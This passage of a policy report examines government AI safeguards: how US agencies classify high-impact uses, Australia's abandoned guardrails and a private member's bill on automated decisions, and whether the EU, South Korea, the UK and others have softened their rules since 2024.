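Agencies rarely use waivers, perhaps because reclassifying a system is easier. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year. To exempt a system from the high-impact category, an official writes a justification, which OMB sees only if it asks. An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has good reason to argue that they don't apply instead of waiving them.

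#### Counting high-impact uses

High-impact uses made up 12% of the AI uses that agencies across the government reported for 2025, compared with roughly 16% for the equivalent categories in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. But agencies reported far more uses overall, so the number of high-impact uses probably rose, from about 340 to about 430.

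NASA accounts for part of the fall in the percentage. It reported 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it started to include research projects, and only one of them was high-impact. Without NASA, the share for 2025 would have been almost 14%. Agencies also exempted 110 uses that they had first presumed to be high-impact. Counting these as high-impact would raise the share of the full inventory from 12% to 15%.

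Even the growth in the total depends on which 2024 count is used. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop's lower growth rate implies that agencies had reported about 2,100 uses for 2024. On either count, the figures suggest that agencies apply the label very unevenly, though they don't show that agencies have stopped applying it.

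### Australia's missing framework

Australia came close to adopting mandatory rules. In September 2024 the government proposed ten guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, which would have bound companies as well as public bodies. Organisations would have had to manage risks, test their systems, enable human intervention and keep records. They would also have had to tell people about AI-enabled decisions and give those affected a way to challenge them. These last two duties would have been the most useful to a rejected job applicant.

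The government abandoned the mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relies on existing law and voluntary guidance instead.

Australia was supposed to get separate rules for government decisions. The Robodebt royal commission recommended in July 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government accepted this at least in principle later that year and consulted the public from November 2024. Ministers still promise a framework, but Parliament has not passed one more than three years after the commission reported.

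Meanwhile, agencies have continued to automate decisions. *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), by the independent MP Kate Chaney, describes a system that decided funding for older people's care for most of a year, with no one able to override its mistakes. Complaints accumulated and the Ombudsman began an investigation. Chaney writes that the government changed course only after a revolt in the Senate, and that even now staff can correct a result only if it is "clearly incorrect", so older people must still accept results that are merely doubtful.

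The next dispute concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. A 2026 bill on the scheme allows computers to make discretionary judgments as well as apply fixed criteria. A program can easily check someone's age, but whether a particular kind of support is reasonable for that person depends on circumstances that a form may not capture.

Chaney introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026 to set one standard for the whole government. Agencies would have to disclose where they use automated decisions, let humans override high-risk ones, and offer a fast review. The bill covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI, so it would have applied to Robodebt. It would not help people turned down by private employers or banks.

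Private members' bills rarely become law in Australia without the government's support. Chaney cites a survey in which more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them and nearly 80% wanted mandatory rules. The respondents were residents of Chaney's electorate who took part in a consultation, so the results may not represent the country. The aged care case is a better argument for the bill, because the government again let a computer make the final decision, even after Robodebt.

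### Have governments softened their rules?

Many observers think that governments have become less strict since 2024. Mark and Morison had already noticed a move towards innovation in the United States, the EU and China by early 2025. To see what this means in practice, suppose that in December 2026 employers in four places use the same AI tool to reject job applicants.

| Organisation | Specific duties in December 2026 | If it ignores them |
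|---|---|---|
| Company in the EU | Data protection law limits solely automated decisions; the AI Act's high-risk duties have not started | A data protection authority can fine it or order changes |
| Company in South Korea | Explanation, human oversight and documentation, if the law treats it as more than a "user" | Usually no investigation or fine during the grace period |
| US federal agency | The seven minimum practices, if it classes the tool as high-impact | It must stop using the tool, but the applicants can't enforce this |
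| Company in Australia | No AI-specific duties, though discrimination law applies | An applicant can complain or sue under the older law |

Much of the softening since 2024 concerns promised protections. The EU's delay and Australia's change of plan both leave applicants with less protection than governments had led them to expect, but neither removed a protection already in force.

One exception is the UK, which loosened its restrictions on solely automated decisions in 2025. Another is the EU, which weakened a duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The AI Act will still require competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems, but only when the postponed duties begin.

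Governments have also added rules. The EU's 2026 amendment to its AI Act bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the amendment did not suspend the Act's earlier prohibitions, including those on some forms of social scoring. The Commission's AI Office also gained stronger powers to inspect and fine certain companies, including those that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models.

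These additions are important, but they don't make up for the delay to the high-risk duties. The new bans protect people from abusive images, not from wrong decisions about jobs, loans or benefits. The AI Office's powers could cover a hiring product that a large AI company builds on its own model, but not a small fraud classifier that a city trained on its own records. South Korea's law is a better counterexample to the claim that governments have softened, because it created duties for decisions about people where few had existed. How strong a counterexample it is depends largely on whether the government extends the grace period.

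The survival of the US safeguards is perhaps the strongest evidence against a general retreat. The Trump administration wants agencies to adopt AI faster and removed many of its predecessor's policies, yet it kept most of the minimum practices and set a new deadline for them. Anex-Ries sees this as a sign that both parties support the safeguards.

Poor compliance has also continued from one administration to the next. In 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, reviewed 31 agencies' plans for following the Biden memorandum. EPIC's *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* identified five main themes, only one of them positive. According to Just Security, Homeland Security was already interpreting the rules narrowly then. The Biden memorandum also used the phrase "a principal basis". A future administration could keep all seven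 practices and still leave many people unprotected unless it also changed the "principal basis" test or checked how agencies apply it.
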